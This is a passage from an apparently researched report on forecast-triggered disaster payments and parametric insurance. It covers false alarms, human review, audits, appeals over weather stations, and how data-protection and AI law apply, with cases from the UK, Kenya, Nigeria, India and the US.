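The study also assumes a version of "no regrets", in which a dollar spent early saves between $1 and $2 if a drought comes and is still worth $1 if it does not. This is reasonable for cash but more doubtful for the seeds and cassava cuttings that Malawi planned to hand out for replanting, since a farmer whose first crop is healthy may have little use for them.

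The assumed value of money paid out when no drought comes matters most when false alarms are common. If a dollar of early spending saves $1.50 in a drought and is worth $1 otherwise, a dollar of payout is worth $1.42 on average when 16% of payouts are false alarms, and $1.18 when 64% are. If a dollar spent without a drought is worth only 50 cents, these averages fall to $1.34 and $0.86. The premium is $1.35 for each dollar of average payout.

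These averages leave out the extra value of money to a government during a drought, which Poole and colleagues include in their model. They found that a country with no other way to act early should always buy some cover. A country that could already act on forecasts with its own money should buy none when the correlation was only 0.2. They also compared the insurance policy with giving countries forecasts and help with planning. This help alone came out best in 26 of 32 combinations of assumptions, and insurance alone in one. The comparison assumes that the help works, which is a large assumption for governments with few staff.

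### Hurricane insurance that pays before landfall

A hurricane policy that pays before landfall could help the holder board up windows or move equipment. *Reask study shows how pre-landfall parametric triggers fund pre-storm protective actions* (Willard, 2026) describes a test of this idea by the modelling company Reask and US government scientists, who used Reask's forecasting system, LiveCyc, to reconstruct forecasts for 16 US landfalls between 2017 and 2024.

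LiveCyc simulates hundreds of possible versions of an approaching storm and runs them through a wind model to estimate local damage, according to Reinsurance News. An insurer could pay when enough of the simulated storms bring destructive winds to the insured building. In 2024 the insurance agency Vave used the system 48 hours before Hurricane Helene's landfall, though only to estimate its own losses.

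To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often the forecasts were wrong about which towns a hurricane would hit and how often a policy would pay for storms that turned back out to sea. Sixteen landfalls can provide only the first figure, because every storm in the sample reached land.

False alarms can raise that price. Suppose a damaging hurricane hits a town once every ten years and a policy pays $100. A policy that pays on measured winds after every such storm pays an average of $10 a year. With the same 35% added for costs, its premium is $13.50. Now suppose a policy that pays on forecasts catches eight storms out of ten, and half its payouts are false alarms. It pays in 16% of years, so its premium is $21.60, which is 60% more than the premium for the policy that covers every storm.

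Paying out on forecasts that are sometimes wrong may still be worth the money if early preparation prevents enough damage. A payout after a false alarm isn't all profit for the policyholder, who may have spent money boarding up a shop. This suggests paying only the cost of preparations when a storm is forecast, and the rest after it hits.

Reask's Metryc model, which uses machine learning, is suited to the second payment. It estimates peak winds at a resolution of 1 km within 12 hours of landfall, and several parametric policies already use it. Balaji (2026) describes the method. If the policy in the example paid $10 on the forecast and $90 on the winds after landfall, the premium would be about $14.30, and a false alarm would cost the insurer $10 instead of $100.

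### Trust after repeated false alarms

A false alarm may also make people less willing to act on the next forecast. In Marketplace's *Better hurricane forecasts are preventing damage and saving money, study says* (2024), the economist Tatyana Deryugina raises this concern about hurricane warnings as an expert opinion. The effect is hard to measure. FIU News' *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* describes a 2026 economic model that includes the long-term cost of lost public trust. Its developers tested it on US military bases and estimated savings of about $200,000 per storm at small bases and more than $70 million at large ones. Those totals also include injuries and evacuations, so they do not show the cost of lost trust alone.

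In a laboratory experiment covered by InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn asked 354 psychology students to play a company that keeps roads free of ice. Treating the roads cost $1,000 a day, and the researchers varied how many false alarms the students had seen. Warnings worked best when they included a probability. Students playing for prize money face a very different decision from families deciding whether to leave a flood plain, but the result is useful for anyone writing the message sent with a payment.

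False payouts may affect trust differently from false warnings, because recipients gain money, whereas people who evacuate unnecessarily lose time and money. Recipients might welcome the next message, and the people most likely to lose trust may be donors, or neighbours who were flooded and received nothing. None of this research tested people who had received a payment, and IFRC based its concern about trust on documents and interviews rather than a survey of recipients.

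A scheme could state the probability in its text message, for example by telling people that their village has a 40% chance of flooding and that they can keep the money either way. Recipients would then know that the flood might not come, and after enough of these warnings they could check whether floods had followed about 40% of them.

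## Human checks before payment and audits after it

When a forecast puts a village's chance of flooding at 40%, money can go out automatically, or someone can review the forecast first. A review can catch a mistake before money is sent, but it delays payment and gives officials a say in who receives it. An audit after payment comes too late to help that season's families, but it can show whether the trigger needs to change before the next season.

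### From automatic payment to advice

The Cold Weather Payment is triggered automatically. *Background and methodology* lists no step at which a forecaster or official can withhold the money once a station has met the trigger, so review adds nothing to the 14 days that payment can take.

Nigeria's 2025 flood scheme in Adamawa added a check by forecasters before payment. The forecast reached the threshold on 7 September, and the national hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed it. Anticipation Hub dates the release of $7 million to 8 September, so the check seems to have delayed the release by about a day.

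National authorities can also refuse to confirm a trigger. In Ethiopia in 2024, flood forecasts repeatedly met the trigger for a WFP scheme, but the authorities declined to validate the trigger because the forecasts conflicted with the government's own data. This case comes from interviews in CARE International's *The Gap Between Building Anticipatory Action Frameworks and Their Activation* (2026). CARE does not report whether floods followed, so it is unclear whether the refusal prevented a false alarm or caused a real flood to be missed. Malawi's national plan avoids such disputes by using only triggers that the country can monitor with its own data, but this may exclude better forecasts from elsewhere.

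Some payout rules only advise officials and do not release money themselves. For crops that failed before harvest, West Bengal's crop insurance used measured weather only to prompt a local agriculture officer to notify the insurer. A joint committee was then supposed to inspect the fields before any payment. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Crop Insurance Schemes in West Bengal* (2022) examined six districts and found that these committees had never functioned. In five of the districts, it found no official notice of such a loss between 2016 and 2021, so the inspections that should have led to payment never began.

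### What reviewers catch, and what they bring back

A person can notice a fault that the payment rule doesn't check for. In July 2019, the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General reported on the kind of rainfall insurance that farmers in Colorado had defrauded. *Annual Forage Program and Followup on Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage Program Recommendations* describes a gauge in another state that recorded no rain for eight months while nearby gauges recorded some. Anyone who compared the readings before payment would have seen the problem.

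Local officials may also know about hardship that doesn't show up in an average. Kenya tested this in 2015 with its Hunger Safety Net Programme, a government cash programme for the dry north. The programme's drought index is a satellite measurement of how green the vegetation is, and its evaluators mention no AI. The programme planned to extend payments to 50% of households in sub-counties with severe drought and 75% in those with extreme drought. County officials could then add smaller areas that they thought the sub-county average had missed.

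In Marsabit county, the index showed only moderate drought in the Saku sub-county, but the county group added five localities there because local people reported severe to extreme drought. According to the Hunger Safety Net Programme's *Drought Emergency Scale-up Payments Process Review* (2016), which draws on interviews from June 2015, the group had three days, too few to assemble all its members, so a handful decided and others accused them of favouritism. Only Mandera county could produce a record of its meeting, so the reasons given elsewhere are hard to check.

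Many county officials distrusted the index. Some believed that Prosopis, a spreading shrub, made the land look greener than the pasture was, but the evaluators call this a misconception. Reviewers can overrule an index because they misunderstand it.

The programme then changed the formula because counties objected. For the next payment, in May 2015, it divided each county's money among the sub-counties in moderate, severe or extreme drought. It shared out 20% equally, 40% by drought status (1 point for moderate, 2 for severe and 3 for extreme) and 40% by population. If a county had three sub-counties with equal populations, one at each level of drought, they would get about 27%, 33% and 40% of the money, leaving aside households that already receive regular payments.

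| Drought status | Share under the first rule | Share under the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 60% | 40% |
| Severe | 40% | 33% |
| Moderate | 0% | 27% |

County drought coordinators were happier with the new formula. Neighbouring communities there depend on each other, and the coordinators had to deal with those that received nothing. But the new formula left less money for the places with the worst drought.

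The evaluators recorded how officials changed the payments, but nobody appears to have checked whether families in the added localities were worse off than families left out. The Kenyan case is good evidence that human review brings back political pressure, but it provides almost no evidence on whether review makes payments more accurate.

The three days were also a small part of the wait. The index showed severe drought in February 2015, and the first payment came in April. In the next drought, the index met the trigger in November 2016 and the first money went out on 23 December, according to Oxford Policy Management's *Emergency payments deep dive study*. More recently, the obstacle has been funding. In October 2025 a Kenyan MP complained that families who depend on the programme had gone nearly a year without payment (Githinji, 2025, *MPs demand an explanation of HSNP*).

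The value of a human check depends on how well reviewers tell true alarms from false ones. Under the invented values used to set the threshold, a dollar is worth $1.80 if paid before a flood, $1.00 if paid and no flood comes, and $1.20 if kept. Suppose a fund receives ten alarms, five of them false, and each would release $1 million. Compared with keeping the money, each payment before a flood gains $600,000 and each payment on a false alarm loses $200,000, so paying on all ten gains $2 million.

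Suppose a reviewer stops three of the false alarms but also blocks one justified payment. The gain is (4 × $600,000) − (2 × $200,000), which is still $2 million, so the review adds no net benefit. If the review also delays the money, so that a dollar paid before a flood is worth only $1.70, the gain drops to $1.6 million.

Human review also adds nothing if reviewers approve whatever figure they receive. The US agency that runs the rainfall insurance had no system for spotting odd readings. In every tampering case that the USDA Office of Inspector General reviewed, outsiders first reported the problem. Reviewers may defer even more to an AI forecast, because a neural network's output comes without a reason that a district official could dispute.

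A scheme can limit these problems by giving reviewers a short list of checks, such as whether nearby gauges agree, and requiring a written reason for any change. It also needs a rule for what happens when a reviewer does not respond. If payment requires a signature, an absent official can stop the money from going out in time, even when the forecast is good. The scheme can avoid this by sending the money unless somebody objects within a set period, such as 12 hours.

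### Stopping when the forecast weakens

The danger may recede after a fund has started preparing to pay. The simplest safeguard is to pay in stages and check the index before each payment. Kenya's drought programme does this by paying 2,700 shillings (about $27) for each month in which an area is in severe or extreme drought. Between November 2016 and May 2017, it made 381,132 emergency payments to 97,922 households, an average of 3.9 per household out of a possible six.

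Payments can also stop too early under this rule. Oxford Policy Management points out that people may still be suffering after the index has left the severe range. For example, a family that lost animals may still be without them after the grass grows back.

For a single payment ahead of a flood, the stopping point should be lower than the starting point. With the values above, the fund should start when the probability of a flood exceeds 25%. Cancelling has its own cost, because staff have done the work and families may have made plans. If that cost is c per dollar, w is the value of keeping a dollar, and v1 and v0 are its values when paid with and without a flood, the fund should cancel only when

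p < (w − c − v0) / (v1 − v0)

If c is 8 cents, the stopping point is (1.20 − 0.08 − 1.00)/0.80, or 15%. The payment would then stay in place if the forecast moved from 28% to 22% and back to 27%. With a single cut-off of 25%, staff would start the payment, cancel it and start it again within a few days.

A stopping rule works only while the scheme still holds the money. CERF could stop its payment for Cyclone Chido because it had made the funds conditional on wind speeds staying high, but the help then arrived after the storm.

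### How to audit a trigger

Staff start keeping records for the audit before any payment is made. For every forecast, including those that trigger no payment, they save the figures, time of issue, model version and input data, along with any human decision and the reason for it. Forecasting centres replace their models, so without these records an auditor in December may be unable to reproduce what staff saw in August.

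Someone outside the scheme then recalculates the index from the saved data and applies the threshold in the contract, which can expose simple errors. In 2014-15 the rice yield in Assam's Dhemaji district was 1,024 kg per hectare, one third below the correct threshold of 1,535 kg. The insurer used an out-of-date threshold of 902 kg and paid nothing. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of schemes* (2017) reports the same mistake in two more districts. Across the three districts, 740 farmers lost their compensation because of it. These yields came from weighed crop samples, but the same check would work for a yield estimated by AI.

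Next, the auditor compares the result with the damage in each place. River gauges and satellite images show where the water went, and a survey shows which households had losses. Whoever collects these data should have no stake in the payments.

The survey has to include places where the scheme paid nothing. Suppose ten floods hit the covered area and the scheme pays four times, three times before a flood and once when no flood follows. A review of the four payouts shows that 75% were correct, but it leaves out the seven floods for which nobody received money. If the designers then raise the threshold so that the scheme pays only once, and correctly, the share of correct payouts rises to 100% while the number of missed floods rises to nine.

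Reviews in this field usually follow an activation, so a scheme that never activates may never be reviewed. The Anticipation Hub guide to running these reviews covers what the partners planned, what happened, why, and what they should do differently next time. In CARE International's survey of 31 schemes, 16 had never activated. Some may have faced no hazard, but one typhoon scheme in the Philippines stayed inactive for a long period in which disasters occurred. A data team at the Netherlands Red Cross told CARE that the Red Cross movement is now studying missed activations.

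In Madagascar, reviewing a missed event may have helped within days. Cyclone Fytia struck nine regions around 1 February 2026 without meeting the trigger of a Red Cross scheme that was only a few months old. The Red Cross and the national disaster agency immediately reviewed the thresholds and changed the plan. It then activated for Cyclone Gezani, a severe storm that hit on 10 February, though Gezani might have met the old trigger too. The new trigger still needs testing on older storms, because a change made within ten days in response to one cyclone may cause false alarms.

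Tracing the money requires contacting recipients, since a bank's certification may not be reliable. One bank in Maharashtra certified that it had credited farmers with an entire Rs 1.01 billion payout, but the Comptroller and Auditor General of India found Rs 9.9 million of it still held at a single branch. A small sample can be enough to detect a common fault. If 5% of payments never arrived, a random sample of 59 payees would have a 95% chance of including at least one who had not been paid. Measuring the failure rate to within two percentage points would take about 460 payees.

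Even this modest work needs a protected budget. In 2024, Kenya's drought agency suspended its checks on whether payments had reached people because of budget cuts, according to *Evaluation of the Hunger Safety Net Programme (HSNP) Phase 3* (Ntale, 2025). Budget problems also delayed staff training in detecting payment fraud.

Finally, the auditor publishes the results, including the missed events and the data needed to repeat the calculation, so that people outside the scheme can check its accuracy.

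### Nigeria's review of its own activation

From 25 to 27 November 2025, the office of Nigeria's vice-president brought more than 50 people to Yola, the capital of Adamawa, to review the September flood payments. They came from federal and state agencies, UN bodies, the Red Cross, charities, universities and the media. Neither Anticipation Hub nor ReliefWeb lists among the participants any of the families who were paid or flooded.

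The participants worked in groups on forecasting, cash, health, farming and other subjects. They placed each activity on a timeline, classified it as a strength or a breakdown, and looked for causes. On the last day they voted on what to fix first. This is a good way to find out why supplies were late or why two agencies registered the same family, because the people who did the work took part.

The review is a poor way to test a forecast. Its summary on ReliefWeb says the flood "occurred as predicted" and affected several local government areas, but gives no river levels, dates or comparison of predicted and flooded places. Those details matter because the river at the border had already peaked on 22 August, more than two weeks before the activation. The review also covered only one state. By October, floods had affected more than 315,700 people in 25 Nigerian states, according to WFP figures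 carried by allAfrica.

Multi-layered triggers, which can start preparations on an early forecast and release cash on a later one, were among the strongest priorities in the vote. Participants also wanted seasonal flood warnings by late March and a clearer division between work done before the trigger and work done after it. These requests suggest that the trigger was not a simple success, since people satisfied with it would have had little reason to ask for more layers.

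The review was not independent. The government organised it with OCHA and WFP, and WFP staff ran the sessions. WFP had delivered much of the cash, and OCHA's data centre had helped design the trigger. OCHA and WFP also published the resulting assessment, *From Triggers to Outcomes* (2026). In March 2026, an OCHA publication that promotes early action by governments quoted an adviser to the vice-president, whose office had convened the review, praising the results (OCHA, 2026).

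This doesn't mean the participants hid anything, and they did record breakdowns. But none of the people leading the work had the job of questioning the result. An outside auditor could start with the number of people who received WFP's cash within 72 hours. Anticipation Hub puts it at more than 83,500, while an earlier WFP account gives more than 73,000. The auditor should be able to establish the correct number from the payee list and bank records.

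In the UK, DWP publishes the exact number and location of Cold Weather Payment triggers during the winter, so anyone with the station temperatures can check the triggers based on recorded cold. DWP does not count payments as it makes them, so its weekly releases give only an estimated number for England and Wales. The releases have not included cost estimates since a 2018 consultation.

Over the ten winters up to 2023-24, estimated spending was within 1% of the actual total, but that does not show whether each eligible household received its £25. *Background and methodology* also describes tables that break triggers down by country, week and weather station, but not by whether the cold was forecast or recorded, so readers cannot use them to count false alarms.

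### What government auditors found

India's auditors looked for losses that had triggered no payment. In West Bengal they checked three blocks (subdivisions of a district) in each of six districts and surveyed 892 insured farmers together with agriculture officials. All 18 block offices reported no failed sowing, mid-season disasters or post-harvest losses between 2016 and 2021, but 443 of the farmers (50%) said they had applied for compensation for such losses.

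The offices' answers are hard to believe, even though an application does not prove a loss. In Hooghly, one of the six districts, the authorities had declared such losses in every block, so the answers from the three block offices there contradicted official notices. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India traced the problem partly to missing data. Five of the 18 blocks had no designated weather station, and 11 of the other 13 received no reports because their automatic stations no longer worked. Without weather reports there were no inspections, which made it look as if there had been no damage.

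The yield figures used for ordinary claims also contained errors. Auditors compared 303 cases and found that in 70 of them, officials had sent the insurer a higher yield than the block's own records showed. The higher figures reduced the chances of payment for 253,000 farmers.

West Bengal then made its scheme harder to audit. From the 2020 monsoon season it replaced measured yields with a "crop health factor" based on satellite and weather data. The state-owned insurer that proposed the method also calculates the factor and pays the claims. The auditors do not mention AI. They asked the state for its claims data in July 2021 and had received none by February 2022. State officials replied that India's remote sensing centre supplied the yield data, but the auditors could not check those figures without seeing them. The state also could not check whether payouts reached farmers' accounts.

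The auditors' earlier national report shows how poor the measurements used for weather insurance can be. In one district of Andhra Pradesh, 72 of 96 automatic weather stations stood on the grounds of electrical substations, although the rules required them to be away from power lines. In Alwar, Rajasthan, the government had directed that stations be at ground level, but only four of 133 were. One insurer in Maharashtra passed on its weather data 19 to 34 weeks late. By August 2016, about Rs 10 billion in weather-based claims was unpaid nationwide. The ministry blamed late state subsidies, lawsuits and checks on claims, among other causes, so faster measurements alone would not have cleared the backlog.

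Follow-up has been slow. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee made 16 recommendations in December 2023, six years after the audit, and the government accepted all of them. The ministry pointed to a new online portal, direct payments to farmers' bank accounts and a planned network of weather stations and rain gauges. The committee was still asking in its 2025 report, *Performance Audit of Agriculture Crop Insurance Schemes*, whether banks, insurers and states were keeping the portal's data up to date.

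In the United States, the agriculture department's auditors found 12 rain gauges with badly inaccurate readings, 11 of which showed signs of tampering. Farmers in one state received at least $8.52 million too much in crop year 2017. That is about a fifth of the $41 million that the Annual Forage insurance plan, which covers crops grown as animal feed, paid in all eight participating states that year. Three farmers received $3.54 million of the excess. The tampering had begun by late 2015, but the agency in charge learned of it only in December 2016, from a private company.

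The USDA Office of Inspector General questioned $43.0 million, about four-fifths of it over the value placed on the land, so bad gauges were the smaller part of the problem. The plan based land value on a state's average hay yield, which combined irrigated and dry fields, so farmers on dry land could insure more hay than they could grow. An audit that checked only the rainfall index would have missed the inflated values.

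The agency agreed to screen the rainfall data and exclude suspicious gauges until someone had investigated them. It refused to recover the $8.52 million because officials expected to lose in court. Under the policy terms, the published index is "conclusively presumed to be accurate" and the agency will not change it. The auditors accepted this answer. The same clause would work against an honest farmer if a faulty gauge recorded too much rain.

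## Complaints and appeals

A farmer who can't dispute the published rainfall index might still win a complaint about being left off the payee list or about how the insurer sold the policy. The type of mistake determines who can correct it and how many other people should benefit from the correction.

| Complaint | Who could correct it | By when | Should one success reopen payment for everyone in the area? |
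|---|---|---|---|
| "I was wrongly left off the list" | Whoever keeps the payee list | While the scheme can still pay for that hazard | No, unless the same mistake excluded others |
| "The reading was wrong" | Whoever runs the station or calculates the index | Before the figure becomes final | Yes, for everyone whose payment depends on it |
| "The station or model does not represent my area" | Whoever assigns stations or designs the index | Before the next season | Yes, but normally only from the next season |
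| "The rule is unfair" | Lawmakers or a court, or the insurer at renewal | No fixed date | Yes, though past seasons may stay closed |

### Missing from the list

DWP normally sends the Cold Weather Payment without a claim, so a household that its computer misses may have no decision to appeal against. *Cold weather payments*, a guide from the charity Child Poverty Action Group, recommends submitting a written claim and asking for a written decision. If DWP refuses, the claimant can ask for a revision within one month, then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of DWP. DWP tells its staff to treat any representation about entitlement as a claim, so a letter of complaint should count as one.

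The time limit is 26 weeks from the last day of winter, 31 March, so it ends on 28 September. DWP's manual gives the example of a parent whose baby was born on 2 January 2020, shortly before a cold week. The parent didn't tell DWP until April but still qualified for the £25.

Most of these disputes concern facts about one household, such as its address, its benefits or a child's age. Work is a common complication because Universal Credit claimants without a disabled child must be out of work to qualify. DWP checks for work on any of the seven days of a recorded cold week, but for a forecast week it checks only the day the Met Office sent the forecast. Someone who starts a job on the third day would get £25 if a forecast triggered the payment, but nothing if only recorded temperatures did.

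DWP's *Cold Weather Payments*, guidance for its staff, also counts a zero-hours contract as employment. A claimant can appeal if the contract had already ended. If it was still running but the employer offered no shifts that week, the claimant is objecting to the rule itself, and a tribunal is unlikely to help.

One wrong entry can also exclude many people. In India's national crop insurance scheme, which bases payouts on estimated yields, banks enrol many of the farmers. A case summary from the Kerala Law Academy describes a bank that recorded the wrong village area for a farmer, whose claim then went unpaid. The bank argued that it was only an intermediary, but a state consumer commission dismissed nine appeals by the bank and held it liable because the scheme's guidelines make banks responsible for substantial misreporting.

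In another dispute summarised by the Kerala Law Academy, the insurer argued that only the banks should pay for missing or wrong entries on the enrolment portal. The commission held the insurer liable too, because it had not checked the data or coordinated with the banks. This is a sensible result for farmers, who can't see which organisation made the mistake.

### A wrong reading

A corrected temperature affects every household linked to the station. Suppose a station records an average of 0.1°C for a week, and a later check finds that it read 1°C too high on one day. The true average is about −0.04°C, so the week qualified. DWP should then pay all the eligible households, even if only one person complained.

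The regulations cover missing readings in more detail than false ones. If the main station can't report a day's temperature, DWP uses the figure from a named secondary station, and then from an alternative. Heathrow's secondary station is Shoeburyness, on the Essex coast, where the sea can keep winter nights milder. DWP used to use the nearest station if a named one failed, but since 2016 it has used the most representative one. DWP's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Social Fund Cold Weather Payments (General) (Amendment) Regulations* (2016) explains that a coastal station's nearest neighbour might be in the mountains.

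A claimant could reasonably ask a tribunal to check whether DWP used the right station on each day and averaged the figures correctly. A reading from a faulty thermometer is harder to challenge, because DWP's manual has no separate procedure for readings that a station sent but later prove false.

A mistaken forecast of mild weather is less of a problem, because the recorded temperatures trigger the payment if the cold arrives anyway. An anticipatory cash scheme that relies only on a forecast has no such second trigger.

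### A station that does not fit the area

The regulations fix the 0°C threshold, the seven-day period and the £25 payment. Until 2016 they also listed the station for each postcode district, so every change to the list needed new legislation. The minister now assigns the stations and publishes the list. The regulations require a review of these assignments every 12 months, and the minister must change any that are no longer appropriate. The criteria include whether the station represents the district's geography and climate and whether its readings are accurate.

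A tribunal would normally have to apply the published list linking postcodes to weather stations, so a resident with accurate readings of freezing temperatures at home would probably still lose. Residents can instead write to DWP or their MP before the annual review. Overturning a link would probably require judicial review, in which a court decides whether officials acted lawfully. Claimants normally have to start it within three months.

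The case of Washington, a town in north-east England, shows how slow the ordinary route is. The Met Office had moved its postcode district, NE37, and eight others nearby from the Albemarle weather station to the one at Morpeth. From 2 to 8 January 2025 the weather met the trigger at Albemarle but not at Morpeth, so eligible households in Washington missed £25 that they would have received under the old arrangement. The House of Commons Library had told people that the cold had triggered a payment, while DWP's website showed none. DWP (2025) acknowledged in a letter that the Library's records still showed the old station.

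The MP Sharon Hodgson raised the case on 21 January. Ozanne and Veal (2025) kept the link to Morpeth in *Annual review of the Cold Weather Payment scheme*, the Met Office's report to DWP. Albemarle is nearer, but its average winter temperature is 3.7°C. The built-up parts of NE37 average 4.4°C to 4.7°C, much closer to Morpeth's 4.3°C. On those figures the decision looks reasonable. DWP (2025) replied on 15 October, nearly nine months after the complaint and 17 days after the deadline for paying for the previous winter, so the reply would have come too late for the residents' January payment even if the Met Office had agreed with them.

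Other complaints succeed. After the MP Kim Leadbeater questioned the use of Sheffield's weather station for the Spen Valley in West Yorkshire, the Met Office recommended moving 22 postcode districts from Sheffield to Bramham. Bramham's winter average is half a degree lower than Sheffield's, so it should trigger payments more often. But the same review moved BD19 to Bramham from Bingley, which is 0.7°C colder than Bramham, so BD19's residents will probably receive fewer payments.

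DWP (2025) applied these changes from the following winter. Reopening earlier winters would have meant paying some households and deciding whether to reclaim money from others. Not reopening them is fair when the choice of station was reasonable at the time. Ozanne and Veal considered the choice between Sheffield and Bramham finely balanced for the districts around Wakefield, and preferred to keep a continuous urban area together. But if a clerk had typed in the wrong station, the affected households should get the payments they missed.

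Complaints from some areas can't succeed under the current design. Brymbo, a village 233 metres above sea level near Wrexham, depends on a station at Hawarden, at 9 metres. Brymbo's winter average is about 4.4°C, compared with 5.1°C at Hawarden, but most people in its postcode district live in the warmer town. The scheme doesn't allow the Met Office to split a district. If it did, DWP could pay Brymbo when Hawarden averaged 0.7°C or below, without installing a new thermometer. The Met Office would need to draw the boundary carefully, because people on opposite sides of a street could receive different amounts.

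Residents may have a better argument than distance or height, because the Met Office matches places mainly by average winter temperature, while payments depend on unusually cold weeks. Suppose two places both average 4.3°C in winter and their weekly temperatures follow a bell curve. About 1.6% of weeks will average below zero if the standard deviation is 2°C, but 7.6% will if it is 3°C. The annual review could check for such differences by comparing how often each candidate station and district had qualifying weeks in past winters.

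The same comparison would show who loses money. In November 2026 the Welsh MP David Chadwick asked how much DWP had saved from changes involving the Libanus and Pembrey Sands stations. UK Parliament's *Cold Weather Payments* (2026) records the minister's answer that DWP follows Met Office recommendations and does not assess savings. This leaves residents unable to judge what a change will cost them, though it does not support the suspicion that DWP moves stations to save money.

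### When claimants overturned the trigger

A legal challenge ended an earlier British weather trigger. In the winter of 1984–85, the chief adjudication officer, who advised local benefit staff, set trigger points for extra fuel payments based on measured temperatures. On 14 January 1985, the officer advised that two weather-station areas in East Anglia and southern England had met the conditions (Hansard, 1985).

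That autumn the Social Security Commissioners, then a higher appeal body for benefits, ruled the trigger points invalid. According to the minister Tony Newton (Hansard, 1986), they reasoned that the law required each local officer to decide whether the weather had been exceptionally severe, so national guidance could not replace the officer's judgment.

The ruling raised the question of who else should benefit. Gordon Brown, then an opposition MP, asked in Hansard (1986) about people whom officers had refused, 170,000 who had received payments under the invalid guidance, and others who had never claimed because they knew the trigger points. The government had already said in Hansard (1985) that it would not seek out old cases, but dissatisfied people could apply for a review. This approach favoured those who heard about the ruling, although a full review might have cost more than it paid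 out. The payments had totalled about £1.7 million, or £10 each, and cost £1 million to administer.

The winter after the successful case, MPs complained that the payments were still unfair, because people in Scotland received nothing at −11°C while officers had declared severe weather in Greater London. The government then put a single threshold into the regulations. *Mr Major's Written Parliamentary Answer on Severe Weather Payments* (1986) announced £5 for each week averaging −1.5°C or below at one of 63 stations. Today's threshold is also in regulations, so a claimant could no longer win with the 1985 argument that guidance had replaced a local decision.

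### Disputes over weather insurance

Proof of a ruined crop does not establish a claim under weather insurance, because the payout depends on the weather reading. An insurer made this argument in an appeal, published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, over a policy called Barish Bima Yojana. It said it had not insured crop yields and that an official drought declaration made no difference. The policy compared the season's rainfall with normal rainfall, weighting some periods more heavily than others.

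Suppose such a policy covers June, July and August, each with normal rainfall of 100 mm. July counts double, and the insurer pays if the weighted total is at least 20% below normal. The actual rainfall is 90 mm in June, 100 mm in July and 40 mm in August.

weighted rainfall = 90 + (2 × 100) + 40 = 330 mm

The weighted total of 330 mm is 17.5% below the normal 400 mm, so the policy pays nothing, even if the dry August killed the crop. But if the contract gave double weight to August and the insurer mistakenly applied it to July, the correct total is 270 mm. The shortfall is then 32.5%, and everyone with that policy and station should be paid. To win this dispute, a farmer needs to show the calculation error, because photographs of the field don't affect the payout.

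Farmers can also dispute the data source. In a Chhattisgarh case on Indian Kanoon, the insurer relied on temperatures from a station in Durg district run by a company the insurer described as independent. Independence is useful, but a farmer could still ask whether the contract named that station and whether its instruments worked.

Farmers generally can't substitute a weather station that suits them better. In January 2020 India's National Consumer Disputes Redressal Commission ruled on excess-rain claims by apple growers in Uttarakhand, which the insurer had refused on the basis of the data sources named in the scheme. Casemine's *Strict Adherence to Reference Weather Stations in Agricultural Insurance Claims* presents the ruling as a precedent for keeping to those stations. This makes sense because the insurer sets the premium from one station's history. If farmers could choose the wettest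 gauge after the season, payouts would exceed what the premium was meant to cover. The same principle should stop an insurer from switching to a drier gauge.

A sympathetic local ruling may also be overturned on appeal. In October 2013, the district consumer forum awarded an apple grower in Kullu compensation for a crop lost to lack of rain, but the state commission overturned the award, according to a later judgment on Indian Kanoon.

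Farmers have a stronger case when nobody explained the policy to them. The national commission ordered the state-owned Agriculture Insurance Company to refund the premiums of 61 mango farmers in Kurnool, Andhra Pradesh, because the company had not disclosed all the details of their crop policy, according to Bar and Bench. A refund returns what farmers paid for cover but doesn't compensate them for a lost crop.

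The Andhra Pradesh High Court seems to have gone further in a case about a 2012 weather policy. The policy had separate covers for rain, pests, temperature swings and wind, each with its own dates, and based payouts on data from automatic weather stations. According to the ruling's published title, failure to explain technical terms undermines the refusal of a claim. On that principle, an insurer could have to pay the claim as well as return the premium. Each farmer's case may depend on what the seller said, but farmers who received the same inadequate leaflet could sensibly complain together.

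None of these Indian cases was decided on a question about AI. If an AI model produced the index, the parties could also dispute whether the insurer ran the model version named in the contract.

### What the law says about automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may use them if a contract requires it, the law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

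The UK replaced its own version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, the new rules have allowed most fully automated decisions, provided that people receive information about them and can comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. Those limits could apply to Cold Weather Payment decisions about people who qualify because of a disability.

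A payment decided for a whole district is only partly a decision about individuals. Comparing Heathrow's temperature with 0°C uses no personal data. DWP's computer then checks the benefit records of each person in the linked postcodes to decide who gets £25. This second step concerns named people, and European regulators treat the denial of a social benefit as a legal effect. A human reviewer could therefore correct a wrong address or add a missing child, but data protection law gives no clear right to have a person reconsider the temperature. If the temperature doesn't meet the trigger, the computer may never open the individual records, which makes it harder to argue that it made a decision about any individual.

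A claimant might cite the EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, but the comparison is weak. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A payout can depend just as heavily on a forecast, but a forecast describes the weather across a district rather than one person.

Data protection law also gives little help to a government that holds a drought policy, because it protects only individuals. It may cover a German charity's list of payees in Nigeria, since the GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU even when the people on their lists live elsewhere.

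The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. For insurance, the list includes only risk assessment and pricing of life and health cover for individuals, so crop and flood insurance are not on it.

A machine-learning model that used phone records to choose which poor households receive a public benefit would probably be high-risk under the Act. A general weather model probably would not be, even if its forecast triggers a payout, because it doesn't assess anyone's eligibility. Checking a number against a fixed threshold does not count as AI under the Act.

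The AI Act's main duties for listed systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For now, benefit law, consumer law or the contract will usually help a person who misses a weather payment more than the AI Act will.

### A workable appeal

Residents need published readings to appeal. DWP publishes its weekly *Cold Weather Payment estimates* fairly promptly, and released data to 20 March 2026 five days later. To check a week that narrowly missed the payment threshold, a resident also needs the station's seven daily figures, the name of any substitute station and the forecast average. A scheme that uses an AI index should also release the records it keeps for its audit.

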